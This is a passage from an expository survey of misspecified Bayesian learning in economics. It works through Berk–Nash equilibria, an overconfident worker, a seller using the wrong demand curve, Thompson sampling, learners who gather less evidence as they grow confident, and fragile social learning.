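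A false belief can also be harmless. Suppose output depended only on the worker's effort and the sum of the worker's and a colleague's abilities. An overconfident worker would underrate the colleague by as much as they overrated themselves, get the sum right and choose the right effort. Heidhues and colleagues show that long-run behaviour is always optimal if ability and the unknown quantity affect output only through a single combined value, such as their sum, and in a certain sense only then.

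A small difference between two wrong models can determine whether an agent ends up acting optimally. Esponda and Pouzo compare two taxpayers who fail to see that the tax rate rises with income. One thinks that tax is a fixed share of income, learns the average rate and works too much. The other thinks that tax is a fixed amount plus a constant share of income, learns the true marginal rate at their own income and works the optimal amount. If the tax on an income of $z$ is $z^2/4$ and effort costs half its square, the first taxpayer chooses an effort of 0.8 and the second chooses the optimal 0.667.

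### Which actions last

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, study which equilibria will last when a learner with finitely many actions and outcomes has several. They call an action uniformly stable if the learner's choices converge to it, with probability as near to one as desired, from every starting belief close enough to the action's best-fit set. A belief is close to this set when it gives nearly all probability to hypotheses whose predictions for that action nearly match those of a best fit. They prove that an action is uniformly stable exactly when it is the unique best reply to every belief on its best-fit set.

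To apply this to the worker, suppose the worker has only three effort levels, 0.55, 0.7 and 1, and records output in a limited number of bands. The worker always chooses the level nearest to the expected return, and therefore switches between 0.55 and 0.7 at an expected return of 0.625, and between 0.7 and 1 at 0.85.

| Effort | Best-fitting return | Best reply to it | Uniformly stable |
|---|---|---|---|
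| 0.55 | 0.608 | 0.55 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.630 | 0.7 | yes |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.7 | no |

Suppose the worker is nearly sure that the return is close to 0.608. Effort of 0.55 is better than the alternatives by a definite margin, and the possible gain from experimenting is smaller than that margin because the worker expects to learn so little. As long as effort stays at 0.55, the data favour 0.608 over any return above 0.625. An unlucky run of data could still shift the belief enough to change the worker's effort, so the proof has to show that this is improbable over the whole future, not just in any one period.

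Raising the likelihood ratio to a small power, which controlled rivals that fit the data by luck in rich hypothesis classes, works here too. While effort stays at 0.55, the odds of a clearly worse rival against 0.608, raised to a small enough power, are a supermartingale under the true law. If a nonnegative supermartingale starts at $x$, the chance that it ever reaches a higher level $c$ is at most $x/c$. A worker who starts confident enough therefore has only a small chance of ever switching. Fudenberg and colleagues take the central observation from Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii and extend the argument to learners with infinitely many hypotheses.

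Conversely, if some best-fitting hypothesis for an action makes a different action at least as good, a learner who starts out certain of that hypothesis can choose the other action forever. The condition has to cover every belief on the best-fit set because a learner with several best fits may favour each in turn, like the coin learner that swings between 0.25 and 0.75.

With three effort levels, if the worker's effort settles, it settles at 0.55 or 0.7. It can't settle at 1, the best of the three, even if the worker starts there with a correct belief about the return. Where it settles depends on the prior and on luck in the early periods, since the best fit at 0.7 is only 0.005 above the switching point. Once the worker is confident, the observer can predict that effort will, with high probability, stay where it is.

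The theorem does not apply with a continuum of effort levels, because any small change in belief makes a slightly different effort optimal. Proving the worker's convergence to 0.618 requires the narrowing argument instead.

A learner may also never reach a stable action. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a central bank fears that fixing its exchange rate would bring a 90% chance of a speculative attack. The true chance is 10%, and a fixed rate would be uniformly stable. But a bank that is pessimistic enough keeps its floating rate, so it never learns the true chance.

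By contrast, when learners believe that their actions don't affect the outcomes they observe, they have a positive probability of settling on any uniformly stable action, for any prior that rules out none of their hypotheses. Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a seller who thinks that a competitor's output is independent of the seller's own. In fact the competitor produces a high quantity two thirds of the time if the seller produces little, and one third of the time if the seller produces a lot. Both choices are stable. A seller who settles on low output forecasts the competitor's output accurately but never discovers that high output would earn an average of 2.33 per period instead of 1.83.

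### Whether testing the model would help

A strictly Bayesian worker can never doubt that ability is 2, but even a more careful worker, who tests the model and is willing to replace it, would find nothing wrong at an effort of 0.618. A worker with a correct model, which leaves both ability and the return open, might still keep the wrong belief. At that effort, an ability of 1 with a return of 1, an ability of 2 with a return of 0.618 and an ability of 3 with a return of 0.447 all predict the same output. A worker who believes the second pair has no reason to change the belief or the effort. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, because some hypothesis in the learner's class exactly predicts everything that the learner's actions reveal.

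*Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies competition between models. Each generation fits its models to the data that the previous generation produced, and models that lead to higher payoffs become more common. A few people then adopt a model with additional hypotheses. If it doesn't explain the existing data better than the old model, the old behaviour survives. Self-confirming equilibria therefore survive every such change, and the worker's error would persist even in a population that constantly tried out new models.

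Such errors are easier to find when behaviour varies more. Suppose effort costs $a^2/2$ in half of all weeks and only $a^2/4$ in the others, so that the best efforts are 1 and 2. The overconfident worker settles on a return of 0.672 and efforts of 0.67 and 1.34. His model now predicts 1.79 in the first kind of week, when the truth is 1.67, and 2.25 in the second, when the truth is 2.34. About 300 weeks of data would typically be enough to detect these discrepancies at two standard errors, and a worker who treated his ability as unknown would learn the true values. Fudenberg and Lanzani draw a similar conclusion about groups. People who share a false model but have different preferences will act differently, so they are more likely to discover the error from their combined data than a closed group of similar people is.

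But a better fit does not guarantee better decisions. Fudenberg and Lanzani show that someone who drops one false assumption while keeping others may overcorrect and earn less than before, and the new model then dies out despite fitting the data better. They also find that a new model can succeed indirectly. Its users may earn no more than anyone else, but their unusual actions can produce data from which users of the old model learn to do better.

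When learners interact, a false model can displace a true one. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) considers people who play games against each other and think that results depend only on their own choices. Such a person behaves as if committed to a strategy, and opponents who understand the game adapt to it, sometimes to that person's advantage. A false model that does badly while it is rare can also do well once it is common.

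*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) studies players who suspect that all their models are wrong and therefore choose cautiously. They can still settle on behaviour whose feedback never contradicts their assumptions. More informative feedback shrinks the set of outcomes in which this happens, but greater caution does not always shrink it.

A preference for simple models doesn't correct the worker's belief either. Jin proves that a learner who switches between competing models settles on the one with the smaller local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of nearly fitting hypotheses shrinks. At a constant effort of 0.618, the coefficient is one half for both the worker's model and the better model, which leaves ability open, so this result gives the better model no advantage.

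An outsider who can set the worker's effort can detect the error much more easily. At an effort of 2, the worker expects average output of 2.47, but the true average is 3, and after about 15 observations the gap would be two standard errors. From those observations alone, the worker would just raise the estimated return to 0.75. But the two averages together, 1.618 at an effort of 0.618 and 3 at an effort of 2, fit only an ability of 1 and a return of 1. The worker would not choose to run this experiment, expecting to be worse off by almost a full unit of output per period and to learn nothing.

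## A seller with the wrong demand curve

When the overconfident worker makes more effort, their estimate of the return rises, which leads them to make still more effort. Esponda and colleagues prove that when beliefs and actions reinforce each other like this, a learner with one unknown quantity and finitely many actions settles on a single action, under mild conditions. A seller can face the opposite situation, where keeping any price for long enough makes another look better, so the price never settles. An observer can still predict how often the seller will charge each price.

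Yaw Nyarko published the example in 1991. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo use, the seller chooses between a price of 2 and a price of 10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 units at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20, and the seller should always charge 2. The seller doesn't know this. They assume that average sales fall along a straight line as the price $p$ rises:

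$$\text{sales}=\alpha-\beta p+\text{noise}$$

The noise is normal with variance 1. The seller considers every intercept $\alpha$ from 33 to 40 and every slope $\beta$ from 3 to 3.5. The only line through both true averages has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, both outside these ranges. In each period, the seller charges whichever price has the higher expected revenue under their current belief, sees the sales and updates by Bayes' rule.

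### Why neither price lasts

The table shows what the seller would come to believe after keeping one price for a long time.

| Price kept | Best-fitting lines | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | intercept 40, slope 3 | 68 | 100 |
| 10 | slope 3.1 to 3.5, intercept $2+10\beta$ | 53.6 to 60 | 20 |

At a price of 2, the seller learns the right sales for that price but underestimates how much sales fall as the price rises, and so expects to sell 10 units at a price of 10. At a price of 10, the seller learns that only 2 units sell, and every demand line that fits this makes a price of 2 look better. The price could settle only on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and neither 2 nor 10 is one, so the price never settles.

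Now suppose the seller charges 10 in a share $\sigma$ of periods. The average KL divergence of a line from the truth is

$$\tfrac12(1-\sigma)\bigl[34-(\alpha-2\beta)\bigr]^2+\tfrac12\,\sigma\bigl[2-(\alpha-10\beta)\bigr]^2.$$

When $\sigma$ is small, the best fit has the highest intercept allowed, 40, and setting the derivative with respect to the slope to zero gives

$$\beta(\sigma)=\frac{3+92\sigma}{1+24\sigma}.$$

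A seller who uses both prices must expect the same revenue from each, so $2(\alpha-2\beta)=10(\alpha-10\beta)$, which gives $\alpha=12\beta$. With an intercept of 40, the slope must be 10/3, which requires $\sigma=1/36$. This is the only equilibrium, because the seller strictly prefers the low price if $\sigma$ is larger and the high price if it is smaller.

The number 36 comes from how far sales differ from the seller's expectations at each price. With an intercept of 40 and a slope of 10/3, the seller expects to sell 6.67 units at the high price of 10 but sells 2, a shortfall of 4.67. At the low price of 2, they expect to sell 33.33 units and sell 34, a surplus of 0.67. Each surprise moves the estimated slope in proportion to its size times the price, so one period at the high price raises the slope by as much as 35 periods at the low price lower it. The seller tries the high price, sells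 far less than expected, and returns to the low price until about 35 periods of slightly better sales than expected make the high price look worth trying again.

### Following the frequencies

The argument so far shows only what limit the share must have if it converges. To prove that it does converge, Esponda and colleagues track the frequencies of actions instead of the actions themselves.

They begin by extending Berk's theorem. Once enough time has passed, the posterior always lies almost entirely on hypotheses that fit nearly as well as possible, given how often the learner has taken each action so far. This holds even if the action frequencies never converge. An observer who knows these frequencies therefore knows roughly what the learner believes and which actions the learner might take next.

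The frequencies also change slowly. If $\sigma_t$ is the share of the first $t$ periods in which the seller charged 10, and $x_{t+1}$ is 1 if the seller charges 10 in the next period and 0 otherwise, then

$$\sigma_{t+1}=\sigma_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\,(x_{t+1}-\sigma_t).$$

The steps shrink like $1/t$. If a clock advances by $1/t$ in period $t$, the share moves along an almost smooth path, whose speed depends only on its current position:

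$$\dot\sigma\in\begin{cases}\{1-\sigma\} & \text{if }\sigma<1/36\\ [-\sigma,\,1-\sigma] & \text{if }\sigma=1/36\\ \{-\sigma\} & \text{if }\sigma>1/36\end{cases}$$

This is a differential inclusion, which is like a differential equation but can allow a range of speeds at some points. The range is needed here because a seller who expects the same revenue from both prices might charge either.

These solutions move to 1/36 from any starting share and stay there. The move is always short on the slowed clock, but it can take many periods in ordinary time. For example, a seller who charged 10 in each of the first 100 periods would then charge 2 for roughly the next 3,500, until the share of high prices had fallen to 1/36.

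The theorem says that over any fixed stretch of the slowed clock, the actual path eventually stays as close as one likes to some solution of the inclusion. This does not by itself prove convergence, because small errors could add up from one stretch to the next. Convergence follows if the point is globally attracting, which means that all solutions get close to it within the same amount of time, wherever they start. Each stretch of at least that length then eventually ends near the point, so the errors do not add up. Esponda and Pouzo verify this condition for the seller, so the share of high prices converges to 1/36 with probability one.

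The seller's belief also converges. At a share of 1/36 the best fit is unique, and the posterior concentrates on an intercept of 40 and a slope of 10/3. The price keeps changing because the two prices look equally good under this belief, so even a tiny shift in it can change the seller's choice.

### An error anyone could see

The seller's model fits the data badly in equilibrium, unlike the overconfident worker's. If the true noise also has variance 1, sales in a single period at the high price are typically more than four standard deviations below the forecast. At the low price, the gap between average sales and the forecast reaches two standard errors after nine periods.

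The check has to look at each price separately, though, because comparing only total revenue with total forecast revenue would reveal no error. The seller expects revenue of 66.67 at either price. Actual revenue is 68 in 35 periods out of 36 and 20 in the other, which also averages 66.67. The averages match because the condition that determines the best slope makes the forecast errors, weighted by price, cancel out.

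An observer who could see only the seller's beliefs could also suspect that the model is wrong, because the posterior has concentrated at 40, the edge of the allowed intercepts. This suggests that a value beyond 40 would fit the data better.

The mistake costs the seller only 1.33 per period compared with always charging 2, and a slightly wider class of demand curves would remove the loss. If the seller allowed intercepts up to 41 and kept the same limits on the slope, the true line would still be excluded. But as the high price became rare, the best fit would approach an intercept of 41 and a slope of 3.5, which predicts revenue of 68 at the low price and 60 at the high one, so the share of high prices would fall to zero.

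### When the belief cycles too

The seller's belief settles because the class contains intermediate lines. Suppose the seller considers only two lines from the class, a flat one with intercept 40 and slope 3 and a steep one with intercept 37 and slope 3.5. If the seller believes the flat line, the best price is 10, but at that price the steep line predicts sales exactly and the flat line's prediction is 8 units too high. If the seller believes the steep line, the best price is 2, but at that price the flat line predicts sales exactly and the steep line's prediction is 4 units too low.

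Each period at the high price, 10, moves the log odds towards the steep line by 32 nats on average, and each period at the low price moves them towards the flat line by 8. The share of periods at 10 converges to one fifth, where these movements balance, but the belief never converges. When the seller leans towards the flat line, it charges 10. One such period typically leaves the odds at more than a billion to one in favour of the steep line, and the seller needs about four periods at the low price to favour the flat line again. The learner that considered only biases of 0.25 and 0.75 for a fair coin also switched forever, but its switches became rarer, unlike the seller's.

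In this case the equilibrium predicts the share correctly but not the belief. Both prices are optimal when the seller gives the flat line a probability of 5/9, but the seller's belief keeps jumping from one side of that value to the other.

Sometimes no single belief makes every action in use optimal. Esponda and Pouzo therefore define a generalized Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each action in use must be optimal under some belief on the best-fit set, but the belief can differ between actions. If action frequencies converge, they converge to a generalized equilibrium. This limit is also an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium if all the best fits make the same predictions for the actions in use.

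The wider concept can allow too many outcomes to be of much use. Suppose the learner who considers only biases of 0.25 and 0.75 can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or take a sure 0.1. It bets on heads when it is confident that the bias is 0.75 and on tails when it is confident that the bias is 0.25, and no belief makes both bets optimal. Every mix of the three actions is a generalized equilibrium, and the share of bets on heads drifts between nearly zero and nearly one forever.

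A mixed equilibrium can also describe deliberate or accidental randomness. If small random shocks change how attractive each price is from period to period, the probability of charging 10 in a given period can itself converge. Esponda and Pouzo proved this for a seller with one unknown demand parameter. As the shocks shrink, the equilibria with shocks approach ordinary Berk–Nash equilibria.

### Choosing at random from the posterior

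Many pricing and recommendation systems randomise on purpose. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws one model from its posterior in each period and acts as if that model were true, so it experiments more when it is less certain. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses such a learner with two actions and two candidate models that disagree about which action is better. The outcome depends on which model fits better under each action.

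- If each model fits better under the action it favours, the belief settles on one of the two at random, with odds that depend on the prior.
- If one model fits better under both actions, the belief settles on that model.
- If each model fits worse under the action it favours, the belief never settles. Its probability distribution does, however, converge to a fixed one that covers the whole range between 0 and 1.

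The seller with a flat and a steep line is in the last situation. Under Thompson sampling, the seller charges 10 with a probability equal to their current credence in the flat line. In the long run the average movement of the log odds must be zero, so this probability must average one fifth. A seller who always picks the price that looks best also charges 10 one fifth of the time, so randomising changes only the timing of the high prices. Both sellers lose 9.6 per period, about seven times as much as with the full range of lines.

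Dai and colleagues also study sellers who misjudge how sensitive customers are to price. Suppose demand at price $p$ is $42-4p$, and the seller is sure that the slope is 3 but unsure whether the intercept is 33 or 39. The best prices under these two models are 5.5 and 6.5. At 6.5 the seller sells 16 units, which is closer to the low-intercept model's forecast of 13.5 than to the high-intercept model's 19.5. At 5.5 they sell 20, closer to the high model's 22.5 than to the low model's 16.5. Sales at each price therefore favor the model that recommends the other price, so the price keeps switching. This happens only if the true intercept is between 41.5 and 42.5, since outside that range one model fits better at both prices. A seller who overestimates price sensitivity can never enter such a cycle.

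The cycle depends on the seller considering so few models. If the seller considered every intercept and charged the price that maximised expected revenue, the belief would settle on an intercept of 36 and the price on 6. For learners with a long but finite list of models, Dai and colleagues expect that most models will usually drop out, leaving one model or a cycle among a few.

### Where the method stops

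Frequencies do not always converge either. In an example from Esponda and colleagues, a learner has three actions and doesn't realise that they affect what it observes. A long run of the first action leads it to believe the second is best, a long run of the second favours the third, and a long run of the third favours the first again. The only equilibrium uses each action a third of the time, but all nearby solutions of the differential inclusion move away from it and approach a cycle. The actual frequencies follow this cycle forever. Because their steps shrink like $1/t$, each lap is longer than the last by a constant factor, much like the doubling runs of heads and tails in the fixed-bias learner's example.

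The general theorem cannot rule out convergence to an unstable equilibrium like this one. It guarantees that the actual path stays near some solution, but one solution starts at the equilibrium and never leaves. To rule out convergence, Esponda and colleagues need to argue separately that the next action moves the frequencies away from the equilibrium and that every solution starting from there moves away.

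Solving the inclusion is also difficult when there are many actions. If the learner has only one unknown quantity, the problem often reduces to tracking its best-fitting value. This value moves along a line and cannot go in circles, so under some conditions the belief converges with probability one. That argument does not apply with several unknowns and many actions. Esponda and Pouzo describe a weaker guarantee that does not require solving the inclusion. An observer repeatedly narrows the set of actions, keeping only those that are optimal under the best fit to some mix of the actions that remain. Every action the learner takes infinitely often is kept. For the seller, this procedure excludes neither price.

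The sellers above care only about the current period. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) fully describes the long-run behaviour of a learner with two candidate models, including a learner who values the future. It gives an example with three actions in which a short-sighted learner's belief converges but a patient learner's doesn't. Patient learners can keep seeing a benefit in experiments because misspecified evidence never quite resolves their uncertainty. With the full range of lines, though, a patient seller's share of high prices can converge only to 1/36, where the seller, like the worker, sees almost no value in experiments.

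### Computing an equilibrium

Most real decisions change the situation in which the next decision is made. A seller's price cut today, for example, might leave fewer customers for tomorrow. Such problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes, in which each action affects both the immediate reward and the next state. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) extended Berk–Nash equilibrium to these problems. In this setting, the divergence of a hypothesis depends on how often the learner visits each state, which depends on the learner's behaviour.

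Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, try to make such equilibria computable. For a finite list of hypotheses, they write the definition as a system of constraints. A rule of behaviour must be optimal under some hypothesis, and that hypothesis must fit the states and actions the rule produces at least as well as any other on the list. Any solution is an equilibrium, but there may be none, because Zhu and Han require the learner to hold a single hypothesis and not a mixture. The seller with only a flat and a steep line has no equilibrium of this kind. Their proof that an equilibrium exists assumes a convex class of hypotheses, which excludes gaps like the one between these two lines.

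They also propose a simpler search, which picks the hypothesis that best fits the data produced by acting optimally on it. They state that the result is always an equilibrium, but for the original seller it is not. The search selects an intercept of 40, a slope of 10/3 and a price of 2 in every period, with a divergence of 0.22, compared with 0.52 in the true equilibrium. But if the seller charged 2 in every period, a slope of 3 would fit the data perfectly, and the seller would switch to 10. The search fails because it evaluates each hypothesis on different data, whereas a learner compares all its hypotheses on the same data.

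Zhu and Han's learning algorithm uses the same criterion but adds some randomness to the behaviour. They tested it on a problem with three states, two actions and four hypotheses, each of which mixed the truth with a different amount of noise (5%, 15%, 30% or 45%). By the end of 1,500 rounds, it chose the most accurate hypothesis about 82% of the time. That hypothesis fits best whatever the learner does, so the test could not distinguish the two criteria.

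## A learner that gathers less evidence as it grows confident

The overconfident worker's beliefs are nearly correct when their model is nearly correct. A worker who overrates their ability by 1 unit comes to believe in a return of 0.618 instead of 1. With an error of 0.1 the belief settles at 0.951, and with an error of 0.01 at 0.995. But Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, describe a learner whose belief can end up completely wrong however small the error in its model, because it collects less evidence as it becomes more confident.

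The learner wants to know its own ability $\omega$. In each period it chooses how much effort $\gamma$ to put into getting feedback, pays a cost that rises with effort, and receives either good news or bad news. The chance of good news is

$$\gamma\,\omega+\beta,$$

where the base rate $\beta$ has nothing to do with ability. At zero effort the feedback is pure noise, and more effort makes it depend more on ability. The learner updates by Bayes' rule but slightly underestimates the base rate. It therefore reads too much into good news and too little into bad news, as people do in some experiments on how they judge their own ability.

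Suppose the learner's ability is 0.2, and the only other hypothesis it considers is 0.6. The true base rate is 0.5, but the learner is sure it is 0.4.

Feedback is useful to the learner only if it might change the learner's estimate, so a nearly certain learner has little reason to put effort into getting it. If the learner minimises the squared error of its estimate plus a penalty proportional to the cube of its effort, then its effort is roughly proportional to the square of $c(1-c)$, where $c$ is its credence in either hypothesis. The values in the table are for a learner that chooses an effort of 0.8 when undecided.

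| Confidence in either hypothesis | Effort | True chance of good news | Prediction if ability is 0.2 | Prediction if ability is 0.6 | Average change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.143 towards 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.013 towards 0.6 |
| 99% | 0.00125 | 0.5003 | 0.4003 | 0.4008 | 0.0002 towards 0.6 |

At an effort of 0.1, both hypotheses predict too little good news because the believed base rate is too low. The false hypothesis fits better because it overstates ability, which partly offsets this error. At an effort of 0.8, feedback depends much more on ability, and the true hypothesis fits better.

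The false hypothesis has the advantage at every effort between zero and about 0.49. A smaller base-rate error lowers the upper limit of this range, to about 0.05 for an error of 0.01 and about 0.005 for an error of 0.001. However small the error, the range never disappears, and a learner that grows confident always enters it.

Frick and colleagues prove that if the learner underestimates the base rate, even slightly, it becomes certain with probability one that it has the highest ability on its list, whatever its true ability. If it overestimates the base rate, it becomes certain that it has the lowest. With the right base rate, it would learn its true ability. The proof assumes that a little effort is easy enough that an uncertain learner always exerts some, and it also covers learners that plan ahead. If all levels of effort were equally easy, the learner would always choose the maximum,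 and a small enough error in the base rate would do no harm.

The theorem does not give the time this takes, which can be very long. If the base-rate error is only 0.01, the evidence favours the truth until the learner is about 93% sure of it, and favours the false hypothesis beyond that point. By a rough calculation, the learner spends on the order of a million periods leaning towards the truth, mostly about 97% sure of it. Eventually a run of misleading feedback makes it confident of the false hypothesis, and the evidence then keeps it there. Each tenfold cut in the base-rate error makes the wait about a thousand times as long. The nearly correct model is good enough over a short horizon, but even half a million periods of stable, accurate belief don't show that the belief will last.

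Comparing the feedback with the learner's forecasts would reveal the error much sooner. Good news arrives about 50% of the time, but the learner expects about 49%, and this gap reaches two standard errors after roughly 10,000 periods. This check doesn't always work. Frick and colleagues note that the same failure can occur even when the predicted and actual frequencies are equal at zero effort.

### Why the KL divergence cannot settle the matter

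At zero effort, both hypotheses predict good news 40% of the time, and the true figure is 50%. Each has a KL divergence of 0.020, so they fit equally well. Certainty of either ability is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because it fits the data it leads the learner to collect as well as any alternative. Certainty of any hypothesis is likewise an equilibrium whenever the information in each observation shrinks to zero as the learner approaches certainty, which Frick and colleagues call slow learning, so the equilibrium concept can't rule out any of the hypotheses.

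An observer might try comparing the divergences just short of certainty, where the tie breaks. That gives the right answer for this learner, but not in general. In a counterexample from the same paper, a learner considers two hypotheses, A and B, and each observation moves the log odds between them by exactly 1. Let $x$ be the log odds in favour of A. Whenever $x$ is at least 1, the true chance that the next observation favours A is

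$$f(x)=\frac{\sqrt{x}-\sqrt{x-1}}{\sqrt{x+1}-\sqrt{x-1}}.$$

This probability is 71% at $x=1$, 53% at $x=4$ and 50.1% at $x=100$. It is always above one half, so A always fits better and the log odds always move towards A on average. But the learner never becomes permanently confident of A, because this average movement shrinks too quickly as $x$ grows. The formula makes $\sqrt x$ a martingale under the true law as long as $x$ stays at 1 or above. By Doob's theorem, a nonnegative martingale must converge. But $x$ changes by 1 at every step, so $\sqrt x$ can't converge, and $x$ must eventually fall below 1.

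The log odds against A are a supermartingale in this example, but they have no lower bound, so Doob's convergence theorem does not apply to them.

### A finer comparison of hypotheses

Ordinary odds have a floor at zero. Frick and colleagues therefore compare hypotheses by what happens to a power of the odds. For a number $q>0$, hypothesis $\omega$ "$q$-dominates" hypothesis $\omega'$ at a belief $\mu$ if

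$$E_{\mu}\!\left[\left(\frac{\hat p_\mu(z\mid\omega')}{\hat p_\mu(z\mid\omega)}\right)^{q}\right]\le 1.$$

Here $\hat p_\mu$ is the probability that each hypothesis gives to the observation $z$, and the expectation is over the true distribution of $z$ when the learner holds belief $\mu$. The dominance is strict if the expectation is below 1.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of $\omega'$ against $\omega$ by the ratio in the brackets, so wherever $\omega$ $q$-dominates $\omega'$, the $q$th power of those odds is a supermartingale under the true law. When the model is correct and $\omega$ is the truth, the expectation with $q=1$ is 1 at every belief, and the odds are a martingale. A misspecified learner may have no hypothesis that dominates at every belief, but it can have one that dominates in some region of beliefs, and the argument works as long as the belief stays there.

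For the learner with an ability of 0.2, take $q=1$ and an effort of 0.1. The odds of the true hypothesis against the false one change by an expected factor of

$$0.52\times\frac{0.42}{0.46}+0.48\times\frac{0.58}{0.54}\approx 0.990.$$

The expected odds on the truth therefore shrink by about 1% per step. They shrink at every positive effort up to 0.25, the effort level at which the false hypothesis predicts the frequency of good news exactly.

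The learner's effort is below 0.25 whenever it is more than about 83% sure of one hypothesis. Suppose it is wrongly 99% sure that its ability is 0.6, so that its odds on the truth are 1 to 99. Its confidence can fall back to 83% only if those odds rise about twentyfold. By the same supermartingale bound as in the worker's case, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%.

A hypothesis that strictly $q$-dominates another also has a lower KL divergence. Conversely, if a hypothesis has a lower divergence at some belief, it $q$-dominates there for a small enough $q$. The proof needs a single $q$ that keeps working as the learner approaches certainty. The counterexample has no such $q$, because the largest one that works falls from about 0.13 at $x=4$ to about 0.005 at $x=100$ and goes to zero in the limit.

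### Tests for where beliefs end up

Frick and colleagues derive three tests from this argument.

- Certainty of $\omega$ is locally stable if, for some single $q$, $\omega$ strictly $q$-dominates every other hypothesis at all beliefs close to that certainty. A learner that starts close enough then converges to it with probability as near to one as desired.
- Certainty of $\omega$ is unstable if, for some single $q$, one particular rival strictly $q$-dominates $\omega$ at all those beliefs. The learner then moves away with probability one, however close it starts.
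- Certainty of $\omega$ is globally stable if $\omega$ alone survives a process of elimination. At each round the observer removes every hypothesis that has a higher KL divergence than some other remaining hypothesis, the same one at every belief over those that remain. The learner then converges to $\omega$ with probability one from any prior that excludes no hypothesis.

The first two tests ignore the comparison at certainty itself, where slow learning produces a tie.

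To see why the local test works, suppose the belief stays close to certainty of $\omega$ forever. By Doob's theorem, the power of the odds against $\omega$ then converges. Its limit must be zero, because at any positive value each new observation would still move it noticeably. The bound on how far a supermartingale can rise shows that the belief probably does stay close. For the instability test, the same theorem applies to the odds of $\omega$ against the better rival. Those odds can't grow without limit, so the learner never becomes certain of $\omega$. The odds also can't settle at a value close to certainty.

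By these tests, certainty of the false ability, 0.6, is locally stable and certainty of the true ability, 0.2, is unstable.

Elimination works well for the seller in the last section, who faced demand of $42-4p$ but was sure that the slope was 3. Suppose this seller considers every intercept from 30 to 60. A seller who expects an intercept of $\omega$ charges $\omega/6$, and the intercept that best fits the resulting sales is $42-\omega/6$. The best fit therefore always lies between 32 and 37, and the observer can eliminate every other intercept. Repeating this step narrows the range to 35.8 to 36.7, then to 35.9 to 36.03, and the range converges to 36. The narrowing argument for the overconfident worker is also an example of elimination. Elimination doesn't require the normally distributed noise that earlier proofs for such sellers relied on.

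Kevin He's model of the gambler's fallacy also passes the test. Someone selling a house can take a first offer or wait for a second. The two offers are independent, but the seller thinks that a poor first offer makes a good second one more likely. The seller waits only after poor first offers, and the second offers fall short of the expected rebound, so the seller concludes that second offers are generally low and starts accepting worse first offers. The first offers that the seller still rejects are then worse than before, so the seller expects a bigger rebound and is more disappointed. If the seller expects second offers to make up half of any shortfall, rejecting every below-average first offer leads the seller to underestimate the average second offer by 0.40 standard deviations. Rejecting only first offers at least one standard deviation below average increases the error to 0.76.

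The learner that buys feedback needs a different global test, because the true hypothesis fits better at high effort and so elimination removes nothing. Frick and colleagues show that it is enough for the hypotheses to have the same ranking by $q$-dominance near every certainty, provided that at every uncertain belief some possible observation favours the higher-ranked hypotheses. For this learner, good news always favours 0.6, so a long enough run of it can bring the learner close to certainty of 0.6 from any uncertain belief. If the learner approaches certainty of 0.2, the evidence moves it away again. It therefore keeps getting chances to approach the false certainty of 0.6, and each time it gets close, it will probably stay. With three or more hypotheses, if the ranking differed between certainties, the learner could cycle forever between two certainties, even if a third were locally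 stable.

### Learning from other people's choices

People who learn from one another's choices can run out of new evidence even when they don't have to pay for it. Suppose they decide in turn whether to adopt a new product whose safety they don't know. Each person has some private evidence, sees what everyone before them chose, and has their own tolerance for risk. As past choices make people more confident about the product's safety, private evidence matters less to each decision. New choices then mostly reveal people's tolerance for risk and add little evidence about safety.

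In Frick and colleagues' model, people learn the product's true safety level if they know how risk tolerance varies in the population. But suppose they slightly underestimate that tolerance. When everyone is nearly sure of some safety level, perhaps 60% of people are tolerant enough to adopt the product, but everyone believes that only 59% are. Every hypothesis about safety then predicts about 59% adoption. The highest safety level predicts very slightly more than the others, so its prediction is closest to the actual 60%. If people underestimate tolerance in this way at every safety level, they become certain of the highest one, however dangerous the product is and however small the error.

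Other errors about tolerance have other effects:

- If people overestimate tolerance at every safety level, they become certain of the lowest level.
- If they overestimate the share of very cautious people and also the share of very tolerant ones, certainty of the lowest level and certainty of the highest are both locally stable.
- If they underestimate both shares, and so think that others are more alike than they are, beliefs generally cycle forever.

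Certainty that a product has an intermediate safety level is unstable unless people are exactly right about the share who would adopt at that level. If they are even slightly wrong, a product of intermediate safety never gets a lasting reputation for it.

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, had found a similar fragility with a different cause. There, people meet at random and privately observe each other's choices, which stay informative, and the unknown quantity can take any value in a range. Suppose everyone becomes certain of some value $\hat\omega$. People whose type lies below a cutoff $\theta^*(\hat\omega)$ then choose one action and the rest choose the other. The belief can last only if

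$$\hat F(\theta^*(\hat\omega))=F(\theta^*(\hat\omega)),$$

where $F$ is the true share of people below the cutoff and $\hat F$ is the share that people expect. The true value of the unknown quantity does not appear in this equation. If the equation has only one solution, everyone ends up certain of it whatever the truth, even if $\hat F$ and $F$ are almost the same.

If the list of possible values is finite, small enough errors do no harm in this setting, but the tolerable error shrinks as the list grows. Frick and colleagues suggest that a consumer protection agency might therefore do better to release only vague information. Vague information would not help the people who choose in turn, since their beliefs can fail even with only two safety levels.

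### When the evidence does not dry up

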